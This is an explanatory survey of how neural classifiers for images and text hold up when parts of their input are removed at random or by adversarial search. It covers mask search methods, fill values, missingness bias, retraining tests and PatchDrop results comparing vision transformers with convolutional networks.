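# How neural classifiers respond to random and adversarial removal of parts of their input

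## What it means to remove part of an input, and two ways to choose the part

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, using numerical parameters fitted to labelled examples during training. It may sort photographs by the animal they show, or film reviews by whether they praise the film. Researchers test classifiers by removing part of the input, for instance by blacking out squares of a photograph or deleting words from a review, and checking whether the answer stays right. The result depends heavily on how they choose the part. Many classifiers keep most of their accuracy when the part is chosen at random, but a deliberate search for the most harmful part can change an answer by removing much less. These tests are useful in practice because objects can be partly hidden behind others and texts can be incomplete. They also show which parts of the input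 an answer depends on.

### Scores, margins and parts

In *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016), a classifier with L classes maps an input x to L scores and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the class predicted for the full input minus the highest score among the other classes. Removing part of the input changes the prediction when it makes the margin negative.

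Removing part of an input also requires dividing it into units, here called parts. For images, the part is usually a patch, a square block of pixels. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that divide a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. Dropping 100 of these patches removes 51% of the image. For text, the parts are words or tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input.

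A mask records which parts of an input to remove and which to keep. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a defence against tampered images, represents a mask as an array of zeros and ones in the shape of the image, with zeros over the hidden region. Multiplying the image by the array pixel by pixel sets the pixels in that region to zero. Removed pixels always need some fill value, such as the black used by Naseer and colleagues, and this value has its own effect on the classifier.

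### Two accuracies from one set of masks

A mask of size k removes k parts of an input. For a fixed k, each input has a finite set of masks, and the classifier's answer under each mask is either right or wrong. We write x_m for the input x after mask m is applied, and y for the correct class.

- Accuracy under random removal is the average, over all test inputs, of the share of masks m of size k for which the predicted class of x_m is y.
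- Accuracy under adversarial removal is the share of test inputs for which the predicted class of x_m is y under every mask m of size k.

Random and adversarial removal use the same masks and differ only in how the mask is chosen. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) makes the same distinction for alterations of any kind, between an adversary that exhaustively searches a set of alterations for the worst one and a measure of the fraction of the set on which the classifier fails.

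Suppose a simple classifier is given an invented eight-word film review, "The plot drags, yet the acting is superb." It adds up word weights, +3 for "superb", −2 for "drags" and 0 for the rest, and calls the review favourable when the sum is above zero. Here the sum is 1, so the classifier correctly calls the review favourable. If one word is deleted at random, the answer stays right in seven cases out of eight, which gives an accuracy of 87.5%. Adversarial removal instead picks the word whose deletion makes the answer wrong. Deleting "superb" lowers the sum to −2, so accuracy on this review falls to 0%.

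Accuracy under adversarial removal therefore cannot exceed accuracy under random removal at the same k. The two are equal only when the classifier labels each input correctly under all its masks or incorrectly under all of them.

### Searching for the worst mask

A modest sample of random masks gives a good estimate of accuracy under random removal. Naseer and colleagues averaged five runs over the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Sampling can't establish accuracy under adversarial removal, because a single untried mask can cause a misclassification. An image of 196 patches has 196 masks that remove one patch, 19,110 that remove two and 196 × 195 × 194 / 6 = 1,235,780 that remove three. If exactly one of those 1,235,780 masks caused a misclassification for each image, accuracy would exceed 99.999% under random removal and be zero under adversarial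 removal.

A machine that classifies 1,000 images a second would need about 20 minutes to try every three-patch mask on one image, and almost two years to do the same for the whole ImageNet validation set. There are roughly 1.8 × 10^16 ten-patch masks, and trying them all on one image would take more than half a million years.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that finding the smallest change of features that alters the output is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, the most basic kind of neural network, so no known method solves every case quickly. The features in that proof are zeros and ones that may flip either way, whereas removal only turns ones into zeros. This restriction doesn't make the problem easier in general, because the first layer of a network can be adjusted to swap the meanings of zero and one for any feature, which allows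 any case of the general problem to be rewritten as a removal problem.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, studied the reverse problem of finding the fewest parts that must stay to preserve the classifier's answer when fixed values replace the rest. For ReLU networks, this problem is NP-complete too, and even roughly approximating the smallest number is NP-hard. Both results concern the worst case and, as Bassan and colleagues note, do not directly determine how long a heuristic takes in practice.

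So experimenters test only a fraction of the masks. The simplest method is to draw one at random. A more thorough method, "worst-of-k", is to draw many and keep the most harmful. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) applies this method to geometric distortions of images and points out that it moves from a random choice towards a full search as the number of draws grows. The number of draws needed depends on how rare fatal masks are. If a share p of all masks is fatal, q independent draws hit at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^q. If one mask in a thousand is fatal, 1,000 draws have a 63% chance of hitting a fatal mask. If one in 1,235,780 is fatal, it takes about 857,000 draws to reach an even chance.

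Saliency-guided removal scores the parts of an input by importance and hides the highest-scoring ones, rather than choosing parts at random. Naseer and colleagues took their scores from the attention maps of DINO, a separate network that separates foreground from background well, and dropped the patches holding the largest share of the foreground. This takes little computation and concentrates the damage, since half of an image's foreground information may be in a tenth of its pixels. But the scores come from a network other than the one being tested, and the procedure doesn't check whether a different mask would have done more damage.

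Greedy search queries the tested classifier at every step. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) describes one such algorithm, SEDC, which first deletes each word alone. If no single deletion changes the class, SEDC keeps the one that moved the score furthest towards the opposite class, tries deleting each remaining word along with it, and continues in this way. For a linear classifier like the one in the review example, SEDC provably finds the smallest set of words whose deletion changes the class, because each word's weight stays the same whichever other words are missing. This guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks. In a photograph of two cats, hiding either cat leaves the other in view, so every first step can seem to have little effect, and the search may reach its limit while trying other parts of the image.

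*Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) applies SEDC to image segments to find an irreducible set, meaning one in which every segment is needed to change the predicted class. In one example, hiding a few segments changes the prediction from "warplane" to "wing". An irreducible set is not necessarily the smallest, since a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the image.

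In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) looked for the worst pair of masks from a small fixed set. With nine large masks, exhaustive search needs 45 evaluations and greedy search needs 17; with 36 smaller masks, the numbers are 666 and 71. They acknowledge that greedy search may not find the exact worst pair. Beam search explores somewhat more options than greedy search by carrying several partial choices forward instead of one. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022), for example, uses it to look for the most damaging order in which to delete words from a text, where exhaustive search would have to try every order.

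| Search | Classifier evaluations to remove 3 of 196 patches | How it can miss the worst mask |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 1 | Almost always does |
| Worst of 1,000 random draws | 1,000 | Fatal masks are rare |
| Saliency-guided removal | 1, plus the cost of the scores | The scores do not match what the classifier relies on |
| Greedy search | 585 | Parts matter jointly but not singly |
| Beam search, ten choices kept | up to 4,086 | As for greedy search, less often |
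| Exhaustive search | 1,235,780 | Cannot |

The order in the table is only rough, because a more elaborate search is not always stronger. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) compared attacks that rotate and shift images. Against one classifier, a many-step search that followed the gradient of the loss got stuck on local peaks and flat stretches of the loss, and left accuracy at 62.69%. Using the worst of ten random draws lowered accuracy to 20.13%.

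The choice of mask also depends on what the search optimizes. Saha and colleagues looked for the mask with the highest loss, which is the one that gives the correct class the lowest probability. With more than two classes, this can miss a mask that causes an error. For example, one mask might leave the correct class at 30% with every other class lower, so the prediction is still correct, while another leaves it at 45% with a rival at 50%, so the prediction is wrong. Searching for the mask that minimizes the correct class's probability minus that of its strongest rival avoids this problem, because the prediction is wrong whenever that difference is negative.

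Any incomplete search for harmful masks can only understate the damage, because the masks it finds do cause errors and it may miss others. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under adversarial removal. A lower bound requires a proof. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses attacks for the upper bounds and mathematical guarantees for the lower bounds.

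### Adversarial examples, and how removal differs

The word "adversarial" comes from research on a different kind of tampering. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term for images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong class. On handwritten digits, 51% of answers were still right when random noise made the images hardly readable, but none were right under deliberately chosen distortions with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation.

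Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" and found a one-step method for producing them, which shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount in whichever direction raises the loss. In their ImageNet demonstration, the shift was the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The definition has changed little since, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input at a very small distance from a real one.

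An attacker who removes parts of an input chooses what to hide but cannot add new content. Someone who can alter every pixel of a 224 by 224 colour image controls 150,528 numbers, while someone who can only hide patches makes 196 yes-or-no decisions. The patch attacks that Saha and colleagues defend against fall in between, because the attacker can fill one square, covering up to 3% of the image, with any pixels. Removing that square is a special case in which the replacement pixels are fixed beforehand. A classifier that withstands every patch attack on a region therefore also withstands the region's removal, but one that withstands removal may still fail against other patch attacks.

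Three black patches are easy to see, and they count as a small change only because the image has 196 patches. Researchers have studied opponents that remove features since at least 2006, when a paper described a game between such an opponent and a learner.

### Whether the true label survives

In the invented review, the mask that changed the classifier's answer left "The plot drags, yet the acting is". Those words are not favourable, so a classifier that changes its answer has arguably made no mistake. Deleting "not" from "not good" even reverses the text's meaning.

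*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) groups definitions of adversarial risk by what they compare the classifier's answer on the altered input with: its answer on the original input ("prediction change"), the true label of the original input ("corrupted instance") or the true label of the altered input ("error region"). The three agree if the classifier's original answer was right and the alteration doesn't change the true label, an assumption Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity. Both accuracies under removal defined above compare the new answer with the original label, so they rely on that assumption.

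The choice of definition can matter a great deal. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules of the form "answer yes if all of these bits are 1" on random strings of bits. By their formulas, if the learned rule checks 100 bits and the true rule only 4, changing the prediction takes about 50 flipped bits on average, but producing an answer that is wrong for the altered string takes at most 5. If the learned rule is identical to the true one, flipping bits can still change its answer, but the new answer is always correct. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition, and *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) likewise argues that a perturbation that changes the true label should not count as adversarial. This definition is hard to apply because altered inputs usually come without labels, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes. That paper uses the original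 input's label instead.

A small removal budget makes truth proximity more plausible but doesn't guarantee it, since a distant bird may fit inside three patches. The larger masks used by Saha and colleagues measure 100 by 100 pixels, so two of them can cover 40% of an image, and some pairs hid the object beyond recognition. Other pairs left identifying details visible. The original classifier got those images wrong, but one that Saha and colleagues had trained on harsher masks got them right, which is decent evidence that the original classifier was at fault. A random mask seldom covers the whole of a small object, while an adversarial search tends to find masks that do, so some of the gap in accuracy between random and adversarial removal reflects lost evidence rather than a defect in the model.

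Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, also start from the premise that even an optimal model may lose accuracy when objects are partly covered, because information is gone. They call a model robust if it does not degrade much faster than necessary. To estimate how much degradation is necessary, they had 20 people classify partly covered objects and compared the models with them. This comparison is imperfect because a network may use background or texture that a person ignores. The covering objects were also either already in the scene or added by the experimenters, not masks chosen by searching for ones that defeat a particular classifier. For adversarial removal, the equivalent test would be to show people images covered by the masks that defeated the classifier.

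## What stands in for the missing part

Most classifiers can't accept an input with missing values. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image and combines their outputs layer by layer, needs a number at every pixel. Removed pixels must therefore be given replacement values, called the fill. The fill affects the classifier's answer, so both accuracies defined above describe the classifier together with its fill.

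### Fill values for images

Black is an especially popular fill. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, trace this to the informal idea that inputs near zero are neutral. They call the choice arbitrary when the mask covers only part of the image, or when the network adds constants to its filter outputs. The mean colour of the training images, a grey for ImageNet, is closer to a typical pixel, but large flat grey squares are rare in photographs. Both fills create sharp edges. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, filled a central square with zeros at each layer of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Activity rose along the top edge of the square, probably because edge-detecting filters responded to the sudden change.

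Blurring the patch softens the edges but leaves some of the content. Jain and colleagues blurred entire photographs and could still roughly tell what they showed. Random colours destroy the content but add a strong texture of their own. *IBO* (2024) describes a milder version that draws each pixel from the image's own range of intensities, which preserves the overall statistics but can still leave artefacts. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes noisy linear imputation, which sets each missing pixel to a weighted mean of its neighbours and adds a little noise. A generative model can fill the patch with something more natural, but it may restore what the experimenter meant to hide. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if the mask covers a dog's snout, the most likely completion is another snout.

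Vision transformers allow something closer to real removal. They turn each image patch into a token that also encodes the patch's position, then pass the tokens through attention layers, which update each token using information from the others. These layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues leave out the tokens of the hidden patches. They do this after encoding the positions, so the remaining tokens keep their original positions. Attention masking has much the same effect. It keeps the hidden patches' tokens in the sequence but blocks the other tokens from using their information. Both methods work on whole tokens, so hiding an irregular region means removing slightly more than the region.

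In *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele trained RVT-B, a vision transformer, to keep its internal features stable under either noise or dropped patches. They compared the resulting models on ordinary ImageNet images and on ImageNet-C, a version with corruptions such as noise, snow and fog.

| Training of RVT-B | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
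|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.6 | 46.8 |
| With dropped patches | 82.8 | 46.3 |
| With patches replaced by noise | 82.8 | 45.7 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the larger gain from noise to its more severe effect on the network's features. This fits the idea that noise does more than remove information, although the table doesn't measure how much either fill reduces accuracy at test time.

### Missingness bias

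Jain and colleagues call the distortion caused by the stand-in itself "missingness bias." They measured it on 10,000 ImageNet validation images by blacking out patches for ResNet-50 and dropping tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. With half the patches blacked out at random, ResNet-50's answers were concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With only a quarter of the image black, its changed answers were already mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones. Its answers also changed quickly when the least salient patches were blacked out first, which suggests that the black squares were the cause. ViT-S still spread its answers almost evenly over the classes, and when an answer changed, the new one was usually related to the old.

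Filling the missing part with the mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour per pixel impaired ResNet-50 to a similar degree. Blurring that part instead impaired it less, perhaps because blur removes less information.

This comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method. To separate them, Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for ViT-S. The bias was already much weaker than in ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced it further. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer or its training.

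Most of these results are curves, but Balasubramanian and Feizi give exact figures for ResNet-50. They removed 16 by 16 patches until none were left, either in random order or most salient first, and computed the area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over all levels of removal. They tested black and grey fills and their own method, layer masking. At every layer, this method extends the visible values a short way into the removed area by averaging neighbours, then passes the mask to the next layer, so the removed content never enters the computation.

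| What replaces the patches | Random order | Most salient first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Mean grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |

When the removed patches are filled with black or grey, random removal looks far more harmful than saliency-guided removal. Layer masking reverses the order. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to scattered black squares looking like a maze or a crossword, while the most salient patches tend to form one connected region that doesn't. When they removed irregular segments that followed the content of the image, removing the most salient first did more harm than random removal even with black, with 0.124 against 0.395. A test that uses only black squares can therefore be wrong about which kind of removal does more harm.

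The outline of a mask can also help a classifier, because a black shape cut exactly to a pair of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. To measure this, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered objects with masks of the same shape, then cut each mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to opposite corners. For sunglasses and obelisks, the object-shaped black and grey masks reduced accuracy much less than layer masking did. In other cases, the mask's colour misled the network, which often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse when the fill was black.

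### Fill values for text

Deleting a word from a text leaves no gap to fill, but it changes the arrangement of the remaining words. Deleting "drags" from "The plot drags, yet the acting is superb" puts "plot" next to "yet" and moves every later word forward one position. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) gives an example in which deleting the word "is" raised the attention from "metric" to "amazing", from 0.07 to 0.12. Replacing "is" with the token for unknown words raised it only to 0.08, because the other words kept their positions.

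Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing tokens from the input of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens with each method, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. Accuracy was highest with attention masking and with the mask token, a placeholder that appears in both models' initial training. On film-review sentences, RoBERTa's accuracy was up to 4.72 percentage points lower with deletion than with attention masking, and BERT's was up to 10.45 points lower when zeros replaced the tokens than when the mask token did.

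Averaging the answer over likely replacement words did worst, often by more than ten points. Kim, Yi and colleagues proposed this method in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) because zeroed tokens produce sentences unlike any in the training data. It may have done poorly because likely replacement words add evidence of their own. For example, the word after "the acting is" could be praise or blame.

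The choice of replacement for removed tokens may matter less for newer generative models, though the evidence here is thin because it covers only two models. In a test of explanations, *SyntaxShap* (2024) compared blocking attention to the removed tokens with replacing them with random ones. The choice made little difference for Mistral 7B and a slight difference for the older GPT-2.

### Retraining on masked inputs

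When accuracy falls after part of an input is removed, the cause may be the lost information or an altered input unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separated these two causes with a test called remove-and-retrain. They replaced a share of the pixels in every training and test image with the mean colour, trained new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measured accuracy on the altered test set.

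ResNet-50 scored 76.68% on intact ImageNet images. With 90% of the pixels replaced at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Missing information therefore explains at most 13 of the 76 percentage points lost. The original network lost the rest because it had not been trained on such images.

The retrained network is a different model, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, and it may use the remaining parts differently from the original. They reply that if accuracy still drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence that the original didn't use those inputs, as their own artificial example shows. Its 16 features all share a source of noise, and only four carry the signal. Removing the other twelve quickly damaged a linear model without retraining, but did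 no harm with it. Hooker and colleagues count this in favour of retraining, because the twelve contain no signal. But a least-squares model uses them to estimate the shared noise and cancel it, so the original model did depend on them.

Hase and colleagues also argue that, for a given trained model, there is no doubt that replacing the features caused the drop in confidence. They object to unfamiliar inputs because the model had no such data to learn from, so its response depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights. They suggest training the model on masked copies of its training texts from the start, so that the model under test is also the one in use. This lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average, raised accuracy under removal by up to 22.9 points, and almost eliminated the differences between fills.

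A retrained network can also learn from the masks themselves. When an importance score chooses which pixels to remove, the shape of the mask depends on the image and can reveal its class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* fills in the removed pixels from their neighbours to reduce this leak. Hooker and colleagues' figure of 63.53% isn't affected, because their random masks did not depend on the image.

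The shape of a mask affects accuracy even when the mask carries no information about the image. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, retrained networks on bird photographs with 90% of each image removed at random. Accuracy was 61.95% when they removed scattered pixels and 5.33% when they removed a single rectangle. Removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours that carry much the same information. They then blurred the importance maps used to choose which pixels to remove, which made the masks more compact. A blurred map can't contain more information about the model than the original did, yet accuracy after retraining fell in 76 of 81 comparisons. A mask chosen by importance may therefore lower accuracy more than a random one simply because it is less scattered.

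### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

Retraining is expensive, and it is impossible for someone who can only query a model. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model alone and adjust its output scores. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact inputs, p(c), and on randomly masked ones, q(c):

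bias = Σ q(c) ln(q(c) / p(c)), summed over the classes c.

If a model answers "tumour" and "healthy" equally often on intact scans but "healthy" nine times in ten on masked ones, the bias is about 0.37. The bias is zero if masking leaves these frequencies unchanged, even if it changes many individual answers.

The correction, MCal, multiplies the scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each class, with both fitted so that the corrected answer on a masked input matches the model's answer on the intact one. On medical images, texts and tables, MCal consistently lowered the bias and often did better than retraining. Built-in support for missing values sometimes made the bias worse, as it did for a decision-tree model on two of the tabular datasets. But MCal is fitted to reproduce the original answer even when the mask has hidden all the evidence for it, so a low bias doesn't show that the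 corrected answers are justified. The corrected model is also, strictly, a new classifier, though it is much closer to the original than a retrained network is.

Other recent work changes the input. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) drops tokens and gives examples of masked images that vision transformers classify correctly and ResNet-50 gets wrong. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input without the content in question and, as a control, deletes the same number of parts at random.

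### Testing with more than one fill

No correction settles which fill is right, so the practical safeguard is to repeat the test with different fills. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) did this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes. They removed patches either at random or in the order given by Grad-CAM, a common importance score, and recorded the area under the model's confidence curve, which is smaller when confidence falls faster.

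| Fill | Random | Grad-CAM order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.008 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

When black replaces the removed patches, chosen patches seem to matter hardly more than random ones, but the difference is 22 times as large with attention masking. Most of the change is in the value for random patches. Switching from attention masking to black lowers it by 0.157, almost as much as switching from random to chosen patches does under attention masking. The black used was outside the range of intensities in the test scans, so it is an extreme case. The study is also small, with 116 test scans, and its model classified 57% of them correctly.

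A fill that suits one kind of data may be strange in another. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses maps of silicon wafers, in which zero means "no wafer here", so zero is a natural fill. Under a similar deletion test, one small vision transformer scored 0.221 with zeros and 0.693 with blur. The paper recommends reporting the fill as part of the method.

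A sound test of removal therefore uses at least two fills with different weaknesses, such as mean grey and blur for a convolutional network, dropped tokens and mean grey for a vision transformer, or a mask token and deletion for text. Under each fill, the experimenter compares removing parts at random with removing the same number by choice. In one such comparison, Guo and colleagues corrupted 10% of the patches given to RVT-B, and accuracy was 71.4% for random patches and 61.4% for chosen ones. Some of the random masks should also be as compact as the chosen ones, which is easily done by moving a chosen mask to a random place in the image.

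Results for each fill should be kept separate. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) uses deletion, attention masking and a mask token but averages over them, which can hide disagreement between them. The search for harmful masks should also be repeated for each fill, because the worst mask for black may be harmless for grey. Each mask found should then be tested with the other fill. If it changes the classifier's answer with both, the missing content is the more likely cause, but if it does so only with black, the black squares themselves may be the cause.

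## Random removal of image patches

The best-known tests of random removal use black patches. In PatchDrop, Naseer and colleagues set a share of each image's 196 patches to zero and measured how often the top prediction was still correct for three families of vision transformers and several convolutional networks. They used ResNet50 as the baseline because it performed strongly among the convolutional networks.

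With half the patches removed, ResNet50 classified 0.1% of ImageNet images correctly, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a vision transformer of nearly the same size (22 million parameters against 23 million), classified 70% correctly. Models in the DeiT family reached up to about 60% accuracy with 80% of the patches removed. The larger DeiT-B reached 37% with 90% removed, which left about 20 patches visible.

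Naseer and colleagues also compared each network's features for an image before and after removal. For ResNet50, they used the values that enter the final scoring layer. For the transformers, they used the class token, an extra token that collects information for classification. They then calculated the correlation coefficient between the values before and after removal. A coefficient of 1 means that removal left the pattern of features unchanged.

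| Network | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| T2T-24 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| TnT-S | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| ViT-L | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Among the transformers, T2T-24's features changed most, but removing three quarters of the image changed them only about as much as removing one quarter changed ResNet50's. The comparison is loose because a class token and a convolutional feature vector are different kinds of quantity, but the accuracies show a similar difference.

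### Removing the foreground or the background

PatchDrop has two other variants. Salient PatchDrop, the DINO-guided removal described earlier, removes the patches holding the top Q% of the foreground information, and non-salient PatchDrop removes those holding the lowest Q%. Each image has only one mask for a given Q, so a single run is enough. The transformers beat ResNet50 in both variants. DeiT-B scored 81.7% on intact images and 75.5% with half the patches removed at random. When the masks removed half of the foreground information, it scored 68.1% in one guided variant and 71.3% in the other.

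*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) repeated the random and guided tests on 5,000 ImageNet images. ResNet-50 scored 44.78% with half of the foreground information removed and 2.43% with half of the patches removed at random. ViT-S scored about 85% in both tests. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because half of the foreground information isn't half of the image. The foreground masks probably covered much less of the image than the random ones. They also tend to form one connected region, which ResNet-50 tolerates better than scattered squares.

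Salient removal uses the same mask for every classifier, so it is not adversarial. For example, a classifier may recognize a boat by the water around it and give the same answer when the boat is removed.

### Why random removal often leaves enough

Removing patches at random rarely hides an entire object. Suppose an object fills 20 of an image's 196 patches. Removing 98 patches leaves about ten of the object's patches on average, and the chance of removing all 20 is below one in a million. Removing 176 leaves about two on average and hides the object completely in roughly one image in ten.

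Neighbouring patches also share much of their content, such as fur, sky or a continuing edge. Away from the image border, only about one removed patch in 300 has lost all eight neighbours when half the patches are gone, but about 41% have when 90% are gone. Information is therefore lost faster as removal becomes extreme, and many of the measured accuracies also fall slowly at first and then steeply. The retraining experiments on bird photographs described earlier, in which scattered gaps did far less harm than a single rectangle, fit this explanation.

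Naseer and colleagues attribute the transformers' success at classifying images from the remaining patches to attention, whose weights depend on the content of the image. They averaged DeiT-B's attention maps over the validation set, with the same random mask on every image. The early layers attended to all areas, but the deeper layers concentrated on the remaining patches. A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere, so it responds to the border of a black square as it would to any edge and passes the result to later layers.

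The transformer doesn't seem to reconstruct the missing patches. In *Vision Transformer Visualization*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022) traced how much of the input image remained visible in a ViT's features from layer to layer. The object stayed fairly clear after random removal, almost intact after non-salient removal and barely present after salient removal. Higher layers seemed to have difficulty recovering the contents of the dropped patches. Naseer and colleagues reached a similar view by shuffling the patches. DeiT models kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks did, and a version without position encoding still performed reasonably well. Knowing where each surviving patch belongs therefore can't be the main reason transformers tolerate missing patches.

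### Architecture, training or black squares

The attention maps show that DeiT-B shifts its attention, but this shift may not account for the whole gap with ResNet50, because the two networks were also trained differently. Naseer and colleagues list DeiT among the models trained with augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and ResNet50 among those trained without it. DeiT's usual training includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, so DeiT, unlike ResNet50, was trained on images with parts replaced.

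Much of ResNet50's collapse at 50% removal is a reaction to the black squares that replace the patches. Naseer and colleagues shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 by 224 frame, which made the object smaller and coarser but removed no part of the scene. DeiT-S still scored 62.9%, but ResNet50 scored 5.4%. Layer masking also more than tripled ResNet50's average accuracy under random removal without changing the network's weights.

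Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, made the comparison fairer by repeating random PatchDrop on pairs of networks with nearly the same size and ImageNet accuracy. Each pair had one ConvNeXt (a convolutional network with a modernized design and training recipe) and one Swin (a transformer that computes attention within local windows). Older convolutional networks had lost half their accuracy after about 10% of patches were removed and nearly all of it after about 40%, but ConvNeXt kept a large part even beyond 50%. Swin was slightly more accurate than ConvNeXt when few patches were removed and much more accurate when many were. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the difference between convolution and attention did not cause the older networks' collapse.

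Malik and colleagues give exact figures for these and other networks. Their images were easier than average, as the accuracies on intact images show, so their figures are not comparable with those of Naseer and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in per cent after randomly chosen squares of different widths were blacked out.

| Network | Intact | 50%, 16-pixel squares | 90%, 16-pixel squares | 50%, 8-pixel squares | 50%, single pixels |
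|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.70 | 2.43 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 11.85 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 97.24 | 70.07 | 16.73 | 23.89 | 26.13 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 97.84 | 88.76 | 33.67 | 58.05 | 47.28 |
| ViT-S | 96.08 | 85.10 | 15.86 | 25.91 | 23.24 |
| ViT-B | 97.54 | 89.21 | 19.68 | 39.97 | 43.27 |
| Swin-T | 97.24 | 91.05 | 47.16 | 85.40 | 18.84 |
| Swin-B | 97.60 | 93.25 | 53.54 | 88.36 | 31.09 |
| VMamba-B | 97.96 | 90.89 | 41.55 | 58.29 | 42.08 |
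| MambaVision-T | 97.36 | 61.79 | 1.95 | 13.73 | 18.56 |

Convolutional and transformer networks overlap in their results. ConvNeXt-B almost equals ViT-B at 50% removal and clearly beats it at 90%. VMamba-B, which passes information along scans of the image instead of using attention, beats both. MambaVision-T, which combines scanning with attention, does worse than ConvNeXt-T. Swin has the best results with 16-pixel squares even though its attention is local, so attention across the whole image can't determine the ranking.

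The width of the removed squares strongly affects accuracy, even when the total missing area is the same. ViT-S divides the image into 16-pixel patches, each of which becomes a token, so removing half the image in 16-pixel squares leaves half of its tokens undamaged. Each patch contains four 8-pixel squares, so removing half the image in squares of that size leaves only about one token in 16 undamaged. Accuracy falls from 85.10% with the larger squares to 25.91% with the smaller ones. Swin's tokens are only four pixels wide, so an 8-pixel square still removes whole tokens, and its accuracy falls much less. When single pixels are removed, ConvNeXt-B performs best of all the networks tested.

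PatchDrop on the 14 by 14 grid suits a ViT unusually well because the removed squares line up with the model's patches. This alignment doesn't fully explain the ViT's lead over ResNet-50, which also does far worse than the ViT with 8-pixel squares. Naseer and colleagues also shifted their masks so that no removed square lined up with the model's patches. They found broadly the same trends, although ViT-L's accuracy dropped considerably.

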